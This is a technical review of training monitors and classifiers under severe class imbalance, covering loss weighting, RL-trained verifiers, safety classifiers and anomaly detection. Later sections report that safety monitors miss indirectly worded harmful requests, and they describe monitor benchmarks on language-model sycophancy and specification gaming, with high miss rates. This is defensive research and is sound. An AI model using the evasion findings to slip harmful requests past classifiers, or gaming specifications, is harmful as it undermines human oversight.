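Wang and colleagues blamed the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, so even a large weight soon makes little difference. They replaced the exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/margin. With this loss, the best boundary in the one-feature example settles at 1/(1 + √w) once the steepness is large. For w = 199 that is about 0.07, and further training does not move it.

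They proved that in a simplified setting with two clusters of data, severe imbalance leaves the maximum-margin classifier with an error of at least 1/8, while their weighted loss can bring the error close to zero. The proof requires a weight near the cube of the imbalance ratio, which would be about eight billion for a ratio of 1,999 to 1. In their experiments, they raised the usual weights only to the power of 1.5 or 2, the highest powers that kept training stable.

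One of those experiments again used cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set and equal numbers in the test set. Another used photographs of faces, and its smallest group had only 33 training images. When networks trained until they fitted every example, weighting barely improved accuracy with cross-entropy but did improve it with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9%. With early stopping, weighting improved accuracy with both losses, and the gap between them narrowed. Training with cross-entropy on a balanced set, made by discarding examples from the larger groups, was also a strong baseline.

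Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the weights with an offset for each class. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to show that subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from the model's output for that class removes the influence of the class proportions in the training data. If 0.05% of training examples are failures, this adds ln(1,999), or 7.6, to the log-odds of failure. The developer can also scale the offset. Multiplying it by 0.7 raises the odds of failure by roughly the factor of 199 in the cost example.

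A developer can apply the offset after training or build it into the loss, and *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives formulas for both. Applying it after training only changes the threshold, so its effect cannot fade, but the monitor's scores must be reasonable. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that unbiased predictions require the original model to be calibrated. If an overconfident monitor gives a failure log-odds of −20, adding an offset of 7.6 will not raise an alarm. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes estimating the offset from the model's own predictions instead of the class frequencies, since a model of limited capacity may not have learned the true probabilities.

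Both forms, like Elkan's correction for the training mix, assume that failures look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption is doubtful for rare classes, because a few training examples may not represent the cases that come up in use.

An offset inside the loss has the same weakness as a weight. If z is the monitor's log-odds, the loss on a failure becomes ln(1 + 1,999e^(−z)). For large z, both this and cross-entropy with a weight of 1,999 are nearly 1,999e^(−z). Wang and colleagues concluded that such offsets are ineffective without regularization or early stopping. Yet in their comparison on cats and dogs, a tuned version of logit adjustment did about as well as their loss, even though the networks were trained without regularization or early stopping. Since training approaches the theoretical limit so slowly, an offset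 may still work in practice long after the network fits all its training data.

Multiplying the output avoids the problem in theory. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves that for linear models, multiplicative adjustments produce larger margins for rare classes even late in training. In the one-feature example, halving the failure's log-odds inside the loss moves the final boundary from 1/2 to 1/3. The paper combines multiplication with an offset in a "vector-scaling" loss. Wang and colleagues found that this loss did 2% better than their own loss on cats and dogs, but only after a much wider search for settings. With the published range of settings, its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

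*Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) warns that when one class is extremely rare, multiplication is likely to make the model misclassify examples of that class. A factor below 1 shrinks the loss on a failure that the monitor scores as safe, so training does less to correct the error.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, also found little benefit from weighting on imbalanced images. It trained networks on images of cats and dogs, with three random starts per setting. On balanced data, the effect of the weights had disappeared after about 230 epochs, and L2 regularization restored some of it. When one class was up to 16 times as common as the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularization. Weighting did help a small network on a simple two-dimensional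 dataset with a 10:1 imbalance.

It is therefore safer to adjust a monitor's threshold after training than to rely on a class weight to set it. In these image experiments, dropping safe examples works more reliably than weighting, but dropping too many loses information, as it does in logistic regression.

### Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Some monitors are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict. When these monitors check answers to questions, researchers often call them verifiers. To train one by reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write several critiques of the same answer, rewards those whose verdict matches the label, and updates the model to make the rewarded critiques more likely.

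Imbalance has a harsher effect here than under cross-entropy. Suppose 75% of the answers are incorrect and an untrained verifier cannot tell which, so it says "incorrect" with probability q whatever it reads. Its expected reward is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

The reward rises with q, so training pushes the verifier towards saying "incorrect" every time. Under cross-entropy, the best constant score would be 0.75, which still reflects some uncertainty. With 5 failures in 10,000 actions, training pushes the verifier towards approving everything.

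The verifier can then get stuck. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, use a common method that compares each critique with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a critique more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every critique in a group reaches the same verdict, they all earn the same reward, so their advantages are all zero. Once a verifier outputs "incorrect" 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 are unanimous and contribute nothing to training. The "correct" verdicts that would teach it to recognise a correct answer hardly ever appear.

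Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, observed this collapse in a verifier for mathematics. About 75% of its training solutions were incorrect, and the verifier quickly drifted towards labelling every solution as false. Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions solved the problem, and the verifier's reward and F1 then rose gradually. Zheng and colleagues also balanced the two when they trained a verifier for scientific answers, so that it would not rely on which label was more common.

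A 1:1 mix prevents the collapse, but the verifier then needs a correction for the real base rate, like any monitor trained on a balanced set. Without that correction, it would raise alarms even when the real probability of failure was only 0.05%, and too many of them would be false. Yang and colleagues' finished verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution and uses the share that call it correct as a score. A developer could reduce false alarms by setting a threshold on such a score after training.

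Weighting has helped a related model that learned from written examples rather than rewards. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, trained a verifier to check each step of solutions to mathematics problems with images. Most steps were correct, so they gave extra weight to whole solutions that contained an error. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that the common one does not dominate:

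| Weight on solutions with an error | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 58.4 |
| 4 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 60.3 |

Training lasted only three epochs, which may be why the weights still had an effect. The gains had nearly levelled off by a weight of 10, the highest tested. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing each.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a class weight is a larger reward for catching errors, but the group formula can cancel it. Suppose a correct alarm earns 199 and a correct approval earns 1. All the critiques in a group are of the same action, so if that action is a failure, each critique earns either 199 or 0. The formula then divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which removes the factor of 199 and gives the same advantages as if a correct alarm had earned 1. Yang and colleagues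 left out this division, so a larger reward would have affected their training.

The cancellation is incomplete when a reward has several parts. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge every sentence in answers to questions from Tencent's search engine. The answers averaged about 11 sentences, of which 86.86% were correct. One part of the reward was for judging whether a sentence was correct, and another was for judging whether it agreed with the supporting documents.

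Ma and colleagues first trained the verifier on written examples and then compared three rewards for reinforcement learning. Rewarding correctness alone made the verifier worse at finding both incorrect sentences and the worst answer to a question. Adding the reward for agreement with the documents helped it find the worst answer, but its F1 on incorrect sentences still fell as training went on. The verifier improved on both measures only when Ma and colleagues also added an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one.

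The improvement was small. F1 on incorrect sentences rose from 0.338 to 0.345, while F1 on correct sentences stayed at 0.924. The rate of finding the worst answer rose from 36.4% to 36.9%, a difference of about one question out of the 214 in the test set.

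## Safety classifiers trained on data with few harmful examples

A safety classifier is a monitor that reads a user's prompt, a language model's response, or both, and flags harmful content. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a language model. In several experiments from 2026, researchers changed the share of harmful examples in the training data or their weight in the loss. Earlier work had tested these methods mostly on images rather than text.

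### Six strategies on one dataset

Mishra and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious request. Of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. Those pairs came from only 509 prompts, because several models often failed on the same prompt, so the data contains fewer than 1,535 distinct failures.

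They fine-tuned five classifiers on about 29,700 of the pairs, of which roughly 1,100 were harmful, and tried six strategies on each:

- plain cross-entropy
- a weighted loss
- oversampling, which repeats harmful pairs
- undersampling, which drops harmless ones
- weighted oversampling
- focal loss

Oversampling and undersampling both raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%. Reaching that share requires using each harmful pair about six or seven times when oversampling, or discarding about 85% of the harmless pairs when undersampling.

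For each classifier, Mishra and colleagues kept the strategy with the highest recall on 5,236 validation pairs. If two recalls were within 0.02, they chose the strategy with the higher F1. They set the threshold to maximise F1 on the same pairs. But the validation set held only about 190 harmful pairs, so a recall gap of 0.02 is about four pairs. At a true recall of 75%, the standard error of a single measurement is about 0.03, so some of the strategies may have been selected by chance.

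The winning strategies gave these results on 6,998 test pairs. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a classifier ranks the pairs. Random ranking would score about 0.036.

| Classifier | Winning strategy | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.654 |
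| WildGuard 7B | Oversampling | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain cross-entropy | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 | 0.675 |

No strategy was the best for more than two classifiers, and undersampling and weighted oversampling were the best for none. Mishra and colleagues wrote that plain fine-tuning "does not work well under this imbalance", but they chose it for DeBERTa.

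The paper gives test results only for each classifier's best strategy, not for all six, so readers cannot tell whether that strategy beat plain cross-entropy by a wide margin or by a few pairs. Llama Guard's lead is also weak evidence for weighting, because it was the only classifier in the table trained with a weighted loss, and the five differ in size and design. The confidence intervals of the other four overlap, so Mishra and colleagues did not rank them.

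### Precision when failures are rarer

Llama Guard's precision of 75% depends on the share of harmful pairs in the test set, which is 3.56% (249 harmful pairs and 6,749 safe ones). The classifier caught about 218 of the harmful pairs, so at 75% precision it raised about 291 alarms in all. About 73 of those were false, a false alarm rate of about 1.1% on the safe pairs.

If only one response in 10,000 were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false alarm rate would catch 88 of the 100 harmful responses in a million and flag about 10,800 safe ones. Its precision would be 0.8%, so a reviewer would read more than 120 safe responses for every harmful one.

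For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. A test set of this size could not confirm such a rate, because even with no false alarms among 6,749 safe pairs, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 0.04%.

The false alarm rate might well be lower than 1.1% in ordinary use. More than half of the prompts were labeled malicious, so many of the safe responses were refusals or harmless replies to suspicious requests, which are probably harder to recognize as safe than everyday conversation. A developer would also correct the scores for the lower base rate, which would reduce false alarms but also lower recall somewhat.

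### A 7% mix against a balanced one

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) also started from Llama Guard 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to recognise unsafe prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan, which has its own slang and political vocabulary. Their main training set had 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe. For comparison, they trained on a balanced set of 2,336 prompts. Both sets contained about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the balanced set had about 13,900 fewer safe ones.

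They also trained on a smaller balanced set without synthetic prompts. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts in their collection were synthetic. They made these by having a model without safety training turn safe prompts into unsafe ones, and human annotators kept only those that were unsafe.

The test set had 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Training set | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
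|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 125 | 1 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 128 | 5 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.950 |
| Balanced, no synthetic prompts | 130 | 9 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 0.952 |

The classifier trained on the balanced set caught three more unsafe prompts than the one trained on the 7% mix, but raised four more false alarms. F1 was almost the same, at 0.962 for the balanced set and 0.965 for the 7% mix, because 20% of the test prompts were unsafe. If only 0.05% of prompts were unsafe, the same recall and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 5% for the balanced set and 20% for the 7% mix. The 20% estimate is uncertain because the 7% mix produced only one false alarm, and a second would lower it to about 11%.

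A shift in the threshold would produce most of this difference. Both models raise an alarm when "unsafe" is the more likely verdict, a threshold of 0.5. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 7.18% to 50% multiplies an ideal classifier's odds of "unsafe" by about 13, so the balanced model should flag more at the same threshold. The 7% mix led by only 0.02 on AUPRC, which does not depend on the threshold. That lead may come from the extra safe prompts rather than the ratio.

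Chu and colleagues call the 7.18% mix natural, but they assembled it to resemble ToxicChat, an earlier collection of real conversations with a chatbot. One of their sources was a Taiwanese chatbot, and annotators confirmed only 48 of its 21,012 prompts as unsafe, or about 0.2%. The true number may be higher, since the annotators read only the 930 prompts that automatic filters had selected. Another 621 unsafe prompts came from an online forum, and the rest were synthetic. The experiment therefore shows that 7% can work as well as 50%, but not what happens at 0.2% or 0.05%.

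### Calibration after resampling

The argument for keeping the original proportion of harmful examples is that resampling mainly achieves what adjusting the classifier's threshold can, and it makes the scores less accurate as probabilities. A developer who trains on the original data can also adjust the threshold without retraining if missed harms or false alarms become more or less serious.

The broadest evidence comes from clinical prediction. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained a range of models on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The outcomes included diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care, and their frequency ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. The researchers trained each model on the original data and on three versions balanced to 1:1. One version repeated the rare cases, another dropped common ones, and the third used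 SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between similar real ones.

None of the three methods improved ranking overall. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for repeating rare cases, −0.004 for dropping common ones and −0.01 for SMOTE. Calibration usually got worse, and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) typically rose by 0.03 to 0.08. In a model of undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people in the data, dropping common cases left AUROC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184.

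The one exception among the datasets was low blood sugar in intensive care, where dropping common cases raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. Even there, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking improved overall but not among the highest-scoring cases, which are the ones that trigger alarms.

Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data, reporting calibration and tuning the threshold. Their comparison makes resampling look a little worse than it should, because they scored the resampled models without correcting them for the changed base rate. Much of the damage to the Brier score comes from a shift in the predicted probabilities that this correction can remove.

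Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested how well such repairs work. Liu trained two kinds of tree ensemble, models that combine many decision trees, on five public datasets. The table shows expected calibration error and AUROC:

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Repeating rare cases | 0.064 | 0.863 |
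| Dropping common cases | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

The last row used Platt scaling, which uses held-out data to fit an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities. This brought the calibration error below that of the original model. But Platt scaling needs held-out examples of both classes, and Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it. With the same split, a developer with five failures would have one or two for fitting the curve.

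Dropping common cases did the most harm on a dataset with only 34 rare cases and 70 common cases for every rare one. The calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributed this to the tiny training set of about 50 examples, because a random balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't be used to separate the effect of size from that of balance. A model that learned nothing from a balanced set would score every case at about 0.5 when the true rate was 1.4%, and that mismatch alone would give a calibration error of almost 0.49.

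Liu also tried correcting the SMOTE models with a formula that, like Elkan's, adjusts for the changed base rate, but it did not help. The calibration error of one kind of ensemble rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while a curve fitted on held-out data reduced it to 0.026. Liu's likely explanation is that interpolated cases look different from real ones, which breaks the formula's assumption. The same problem could affect a monitor trained on synthetic failures. If it did, adjusting for the base rate would not recover real probabilities, and the developer would need some natural failures to check the scores against.

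Class weights can make a classifier less reliable on text unlike its training data. When Górski and colleagues added them to their Polish classifier, macro F1 rose on familiar text but fell on adversarial prompts, and calibration on those prompts got worse. The mix of categories in the test set also affected their results. Because 97% of the adversarial prompts concerned crime, a classifier that flagged every text as crime and nothing else would have scored 0.910 on micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories.

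### When a threshold has nothing to work with

A threshold can only use the ranking that the model has learned, and that learning can go wrong. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) describes language models that, after fine-tuning on the full, imbalanced data, rated over 90% of test cases "Low", the most common threat level, whatever the input. Their accuracy looked high, but their macro F1 was poor. Training on a balanced subset with only 111 examples of each level raised macro F1 substantially for every model.

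These results are for predicted labels, so they do not show whether the models' underlying scores still separated the threats. If the scores did, a different threshold might have worked as well as balancing, but no threshold could have recovered the serious cases if every case got nearly the same score for the same reasons.

The second possibility becomes more likely as failures get rarer. Chu and colleagues trained in batches of 32 prompts. With 7.18% of prompts unsafe, about nine batches in ten include an unsafe prompt. With 0.05% unsafe, only about one batch in 63 would, and a full pass through 16,267 prompts would include about eight unsafe ones. Between those, the model would go through about 60 updates that could only push its scores down.

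The clinical datasets do not test what happens when there are few positive examples. Even the rarest outcome, low blood sugar, had almost 68,000 positive cases, or 1.85% of 3.7 million. Andersen and colleagues accept that their findings may not hold for very small, highly imbalanced data. They tested only a 1:1 ratio but suggest that a milder one, such as 1:4, might distort the scores less. Mishra and colleagues resampled to 1:4 but did not report calibration.

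Some resampling may therefore help a monitor learn, provided the developer corrects the scores afterwards. The natural mix works better when it already contains enough failures to learn a good ranking, as most of the clinical data did.

### Failures that people are less likely to notice

In *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026) studied training data that underrepresents some kinds of failure more than others. Correcting for the base rate cannot fix this imbalance. In their bankruptcy example, small firms that fail may disappear from the records while those that survive remain, so small firms look safer than they are.

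An agent's failures could go missing from the training data in the same way. Suppose users report nine in ten wrongful deletions, because they notice the files are gone, but only one in ten leaked credentials. If unreported failures never reach the training set, the odds of failure in the data are multiplied by about 0.9 for deletions and 0.1 for credential uploads. If a deletion and an upload each have a 1% chance of being a failure, a monitor that fits this data perfectly would score the deletion at about 0.9% and the upload at about 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.5%, it would flag the deletion and approve the upload. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the upload would also flag deletions with a real risk of little more than 0.1%.

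Hosseininasab and Shugan proved that the size of such gaps cannot be determined from the training data alone. Their partial remedy divides the data into regions, trains a classifier for each on the common cases from that region and the rare cases from all regions, and then combines the classifiers. On standard datasets with simulated gaps, this method had higher F1 scores than existing methods. Existing methods did best when failures were equally scarce everywhere, so the remedy makes sense only if a developer has reason to suspect uneven reporting.

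A test set drawn from the same records has the same gaps, so testing on it doesn't reveal the problem. Hosseininasab and Shugan therefore recommend testing on data collected without those gaps, for example by labelling extra cases in the suspected regions. For the agent, this would mean having people inspect a random sample of credential uploads, including those nobody complained about.

### A large training set without the right failures

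Adding more data does not help much if the new failures are of a different kind. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test of 3,010 responses by language models, half of them misbehaviour and half matched benign responses. It covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, such as adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested
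- specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task or its evaluation instead of doing what the task intended

They then assembled 153,581 training examples of misbehaviour that is relatively easy to produce and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to give a yes-or-no verdict. They mainly wanted to know whether the training would carry over to specification gaming, which they treat as unseen in training.

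Training on insecure code cut the miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on all 153,581 examples still left the miss rate for specification gaming in code at 70%. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size, training on all the examples raised that miss rate from 43% to 78%.

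After training on insecure code alone, the larger model missed more specification gaming partly because it had become less likely to flag any code. Before training, it flagged 57% of the specification gaming in code but also 47% of the benign code, so its verdicts were not much better than guesses. After training, it flagged 10% of the gaming and 1% of the benign code. A threshold on its scores might have caught some of the gaming it missed, but Yang and colleagues measured only its verdicts.

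Training on sycophantic answers had the opposite effect. The smaller model then had low miss rates in almost every category, but its false alarm rates ranged from 64% to 93%. A developer who looked only at the miss rates would have mistaken this for successful transfer.

### Training on indirectly worded requests

Carefully chosen additions to the training data can help a monitor catch failures that no threshold would catch, but they can also teach it the wrong pattern. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that asked for the same thing and ranged from indirect to blunt. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Safety classifiers also did worse on the indirect versions, so they tended to miss the requests that the model would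 answer.

Even with thresholds lowered to give a 10% false alarm rate, four classifiers on average failed to flag more than a third of the requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

Karne then fine-tuned one of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the harmful requests. After each training run, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows recall on 105 new, indirectly worded requests that the Gemma model answers. The last column covers harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

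| Training data | Recall | False alarms, ordinary wording | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

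Training on all three versions of the harmful requests brought recall to 98%, but the classifier then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Indirect wording appeared in the training data only under the harmful label, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of harm. The usual check, the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, would not have revealed this because it was still 0.7%. If a tenth of harmless requests were indirect, the overall rate would be about 2.2%, three times what the developer expected.

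Rewriting harmless requests in the same three versions solved most of the problem. False alarms on indirect requests fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%. The training sets differed in which writing styles appeared under each label. The class ratio cannot explain the differences in results, because every set was balanced between harmful and harmless examples.

The classifier still raised false alarms on safe prompts that contained alarming words. To reduce these, Karne added 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from a public test of models that refuse too much. The false alarm rate on alarming words fell by only one point, to 8.3%, while average recall on 24 other collections of harmful prompts fell from 55% to 44%, the same as before any training. Many of the added prompts were indirect and close to harmful subjects, so the classifier learned to treat similar prompts as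 safe even when they were harmful. When Karne added them to the training set that had only the original wordings, recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to under 4%.

Karne made a better-matched addition by rewriting safe requests that contained alarming words at all three levels of directness, and also penalised the classifier for moving its scores on harmless text away from their original values. False alarms on safe requests with alarming words fell to 4.8%, and recall on indirect requests was 88%. However, recall on unseen harmful requests that used persuasion fell from 36% to 23%.

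## Anomaly detection in networks and computer systems

A developer with too few failures to train on can instead model normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. Security researchers have used this approach, called anomaly detection, to look for intruders in computer networks since the 1980s. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* contrasts it with signature detection, in which designers write down the patterns of known attacks and search for matches. Signatures tend to miss attacks nobody has described yet. An anomaly detector may catch a new attack, or an employee abusing legitimate access, but an attacker can also train it to treat the abuse as normal.

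### Distance from a learned centre

Deep SVDD, a method from 2018, trains a neural network to place normal examples close together. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, described how it works before extending it:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the example from them. Keep the half that compresses.
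2. Run the training data through that half, and fix the centre c at the average of its outputs.
3. Train the network further to minimise the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖², where φ(x) is its output for example x.
4. Score each new example by its distance from c, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

To pull thousands of outputs towards the point c, the network has to keep what normal examples share and discard what varies between them. An example without the shared features then tends to land further from c. None of these steps requires labelled failures, and five unlabelled failures among 10,000 actions would barely affect the average. The developer can also set the threshold without failures, for instance at the distance that 1% of held-out normal actions exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate, but measuring the miss rate requires real failures.

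The loss also has a useless solution, much like the constant monitor under cross-entropy. A network that outputs c for every input has a loss of zero, so designers have to restrict the network to rule this out.

### Adding a few failures or unrelated outliers

Ruff and colleagues' extension, Deep SAD, keeps the squared distance as the loss for unlabelled examples and examples labelled normal. It uses the inverse, 1/‖φ(x) − c‖², for labelled failures, so the loss is very large for a failure near the centre and almost zero for one far away.

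Suppose all 10,000 actions start at a distance of 0.1 from c, and the developer has labelled only the five failures. The other 9,995 actions each have a loss of 0.01, or about 100 in total. The failures each have a loss of 100, or 500 in total, so they make up five sixths of the loss even without a class weight. Once training has pushed the failures to a distance of 1, their total loss falls to 5. The inverse term also penalises the useless solution, because a failure placed at c would have an enormous loss. Ruff and colleagues first tried subtracting the squared distance of each failure, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged.

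An ordinary classifier learns features that the labelled failures share, so it can miss a new kind of failure that lacks them. Deep SAD trains a network to map normal examples close to a fixed point c and labelled failures far from it, in any direction. It then treats any input that lands far from c as an anomaly, even one that doesn't resemble the labelled failures.

Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed in 2018, trains a detector on unrelated data in place of real failures. A detector for faulty machine parts, for example, could train on photographs of good parts and random photographs from the internet, and learn to give the random ones high anomaly scores. For a coding agent, the outliers might be commands from unrelated servers. Such data is easy to collect, but a wrongful deletion looks much more like the agent's other deletions than like another server's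 commands, so this training may do little to help a monitor catch it.

### How much a few labels help

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 detection methods on 57 datasets of numerical features, including some they extracted from images and text. Fourteen methods used no labels, seven combined a few labelled anomalies with unlabelled data, and nine were ordinary classifiers. Each method trained on 70% of a dataset and ranked the rest.

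None of the methods that used no labels was statistically better than the others. When 1% of the training anomalies were labeled, the median AUROC was 0.76 for methods designed to use a few labels and 0.61 for ordinary classifiers. With 5% labeled, the medians were 0.81 and 0.73, respectively. Most of the methods designed for few labels needed labels for 1% of the anomalies to beat the best method that used none, while most classifiers needed 10%.

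These percentages are shares of the anomalies, not of all the data. *ICLAD* (2026) lists 2,329 anomalies in one of the network datasets, so 1% of those in the training portion is about 16. It lists 239 in a breast cancer dataset, where 1% of the training anomalies is one or two.

More recent benchmarks have widened the comparison. Two from 2025, Text-ADBench and MMAD, cover text and images but test only methods without labels. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, tested 36 methods on 61 datasets and varied the share of anomalies with labels. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on numerical data for Deep SAD, for DevNet (a network that learns to score labelled anomalies well above normal data) and for CatBoost (a general classifier that combines decision trees):

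| Method | 1% labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Deep SAD | 0.379 | 0.568 | 0.752 | 0.813 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

The median for methods without labels was 0.365, so Deep SAD gained very little from the first 1% of labels. DevNet gained far more, but CatBoost had overtaken it once 10% of the labels were available.

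Yao and colleagues also tested foundation models for tables, which are pretrained on many datasets and then take the labelled examples as context. With five labelled anomalies per dataset, one of these models, LimiX, scored 0.641, compared with 0.578 for PReNet, a specialised anomaly detector. With only one, specialised methods remained competitive. *FlexTab* (2026) reports a similar pattern among foundation models, where a version trained for anomaly detection leads when 1% of labels are available and falls slightly behind general ones when nearly all are. In the *ICLAD* paper's experiments, its pretrained detector performed about as well as DevNet and PReNet with 1% of labels and better with 10%.

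The specialised methods' advantage depended on training with the right kinds of anomaly. When Yao and colleagues trained detectors on obvious anomalies and tested them on a mixture of those and subtler kinds, DevNet and similar methods fell behind CatBoost and the foundation models. On one dataset, DevNet gave near-zero scores to anomalies of a kind absent from its training data. Deep SAD is designed to allow for new kinds of failure, but a few labelled examples can still bias a detector towards the kinds they represent.

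### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Anomalies are much more common in these benchmarks than intrusions are in a real network. They make up 2.4% of the network dataset above, more than a thousand times the rate Axelsson assumed.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that flagged all 20 intrusive records and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would also flag about 10 harmless records, so a third of its alarms would be false.

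| Intrusions detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision by only eight points, while raising the false alarm rate a hundredfold makes almost every alarm false. Axelsson therefore concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. He had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but research on operators of power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

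In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) compared this requirement with published tests. Both anomaly detectors for which he had error rates raised false alarms at least ten times too often. With the weaker detectors in his comparison, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real. He doubted that even signature detectors could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half the attacks, but by the following year the best one in a large US military evaluation came close. Detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, and catching new attacks is the main reason to want an anomaly detector.

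The base rate also depends on whether the monitor judges single actions or whole sessions. If the 10,000 agent actions came from 200 sessions and the five failures fell in different sessions, 0.05% of actions but 2.5% of sessions would contain a failure. At a given false alarm rate, this higher base rate makes high precision easier to reach when judging sessions. However, a session is more likely than a single action to include something harmless that looks odd, so a developer has to measure the false alarm rate per session too.

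### Predicting failed training runs

Training a language model is a long computation that can fail, and a monitor that detects a failing run early can save much of its cost. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors do this. They collected real training logs with four kinds of failure: the loss jumped and never recovered, the reward collapsed, a metric became infinite or undefined, or the KL divergence grew very large. KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model.

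Zhao and colleagues drew 100 failed runs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. Each monitor checked a run up to four times, using only what the log contained by then, and could raise one alarm. They set each monitor's threshold on runs from other sources, to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Rule for sudden jumps in the loss | 17% |
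| Claude Opus 5 | 29% |
| Rule for the size of training updates (gradient norm) | 30% |
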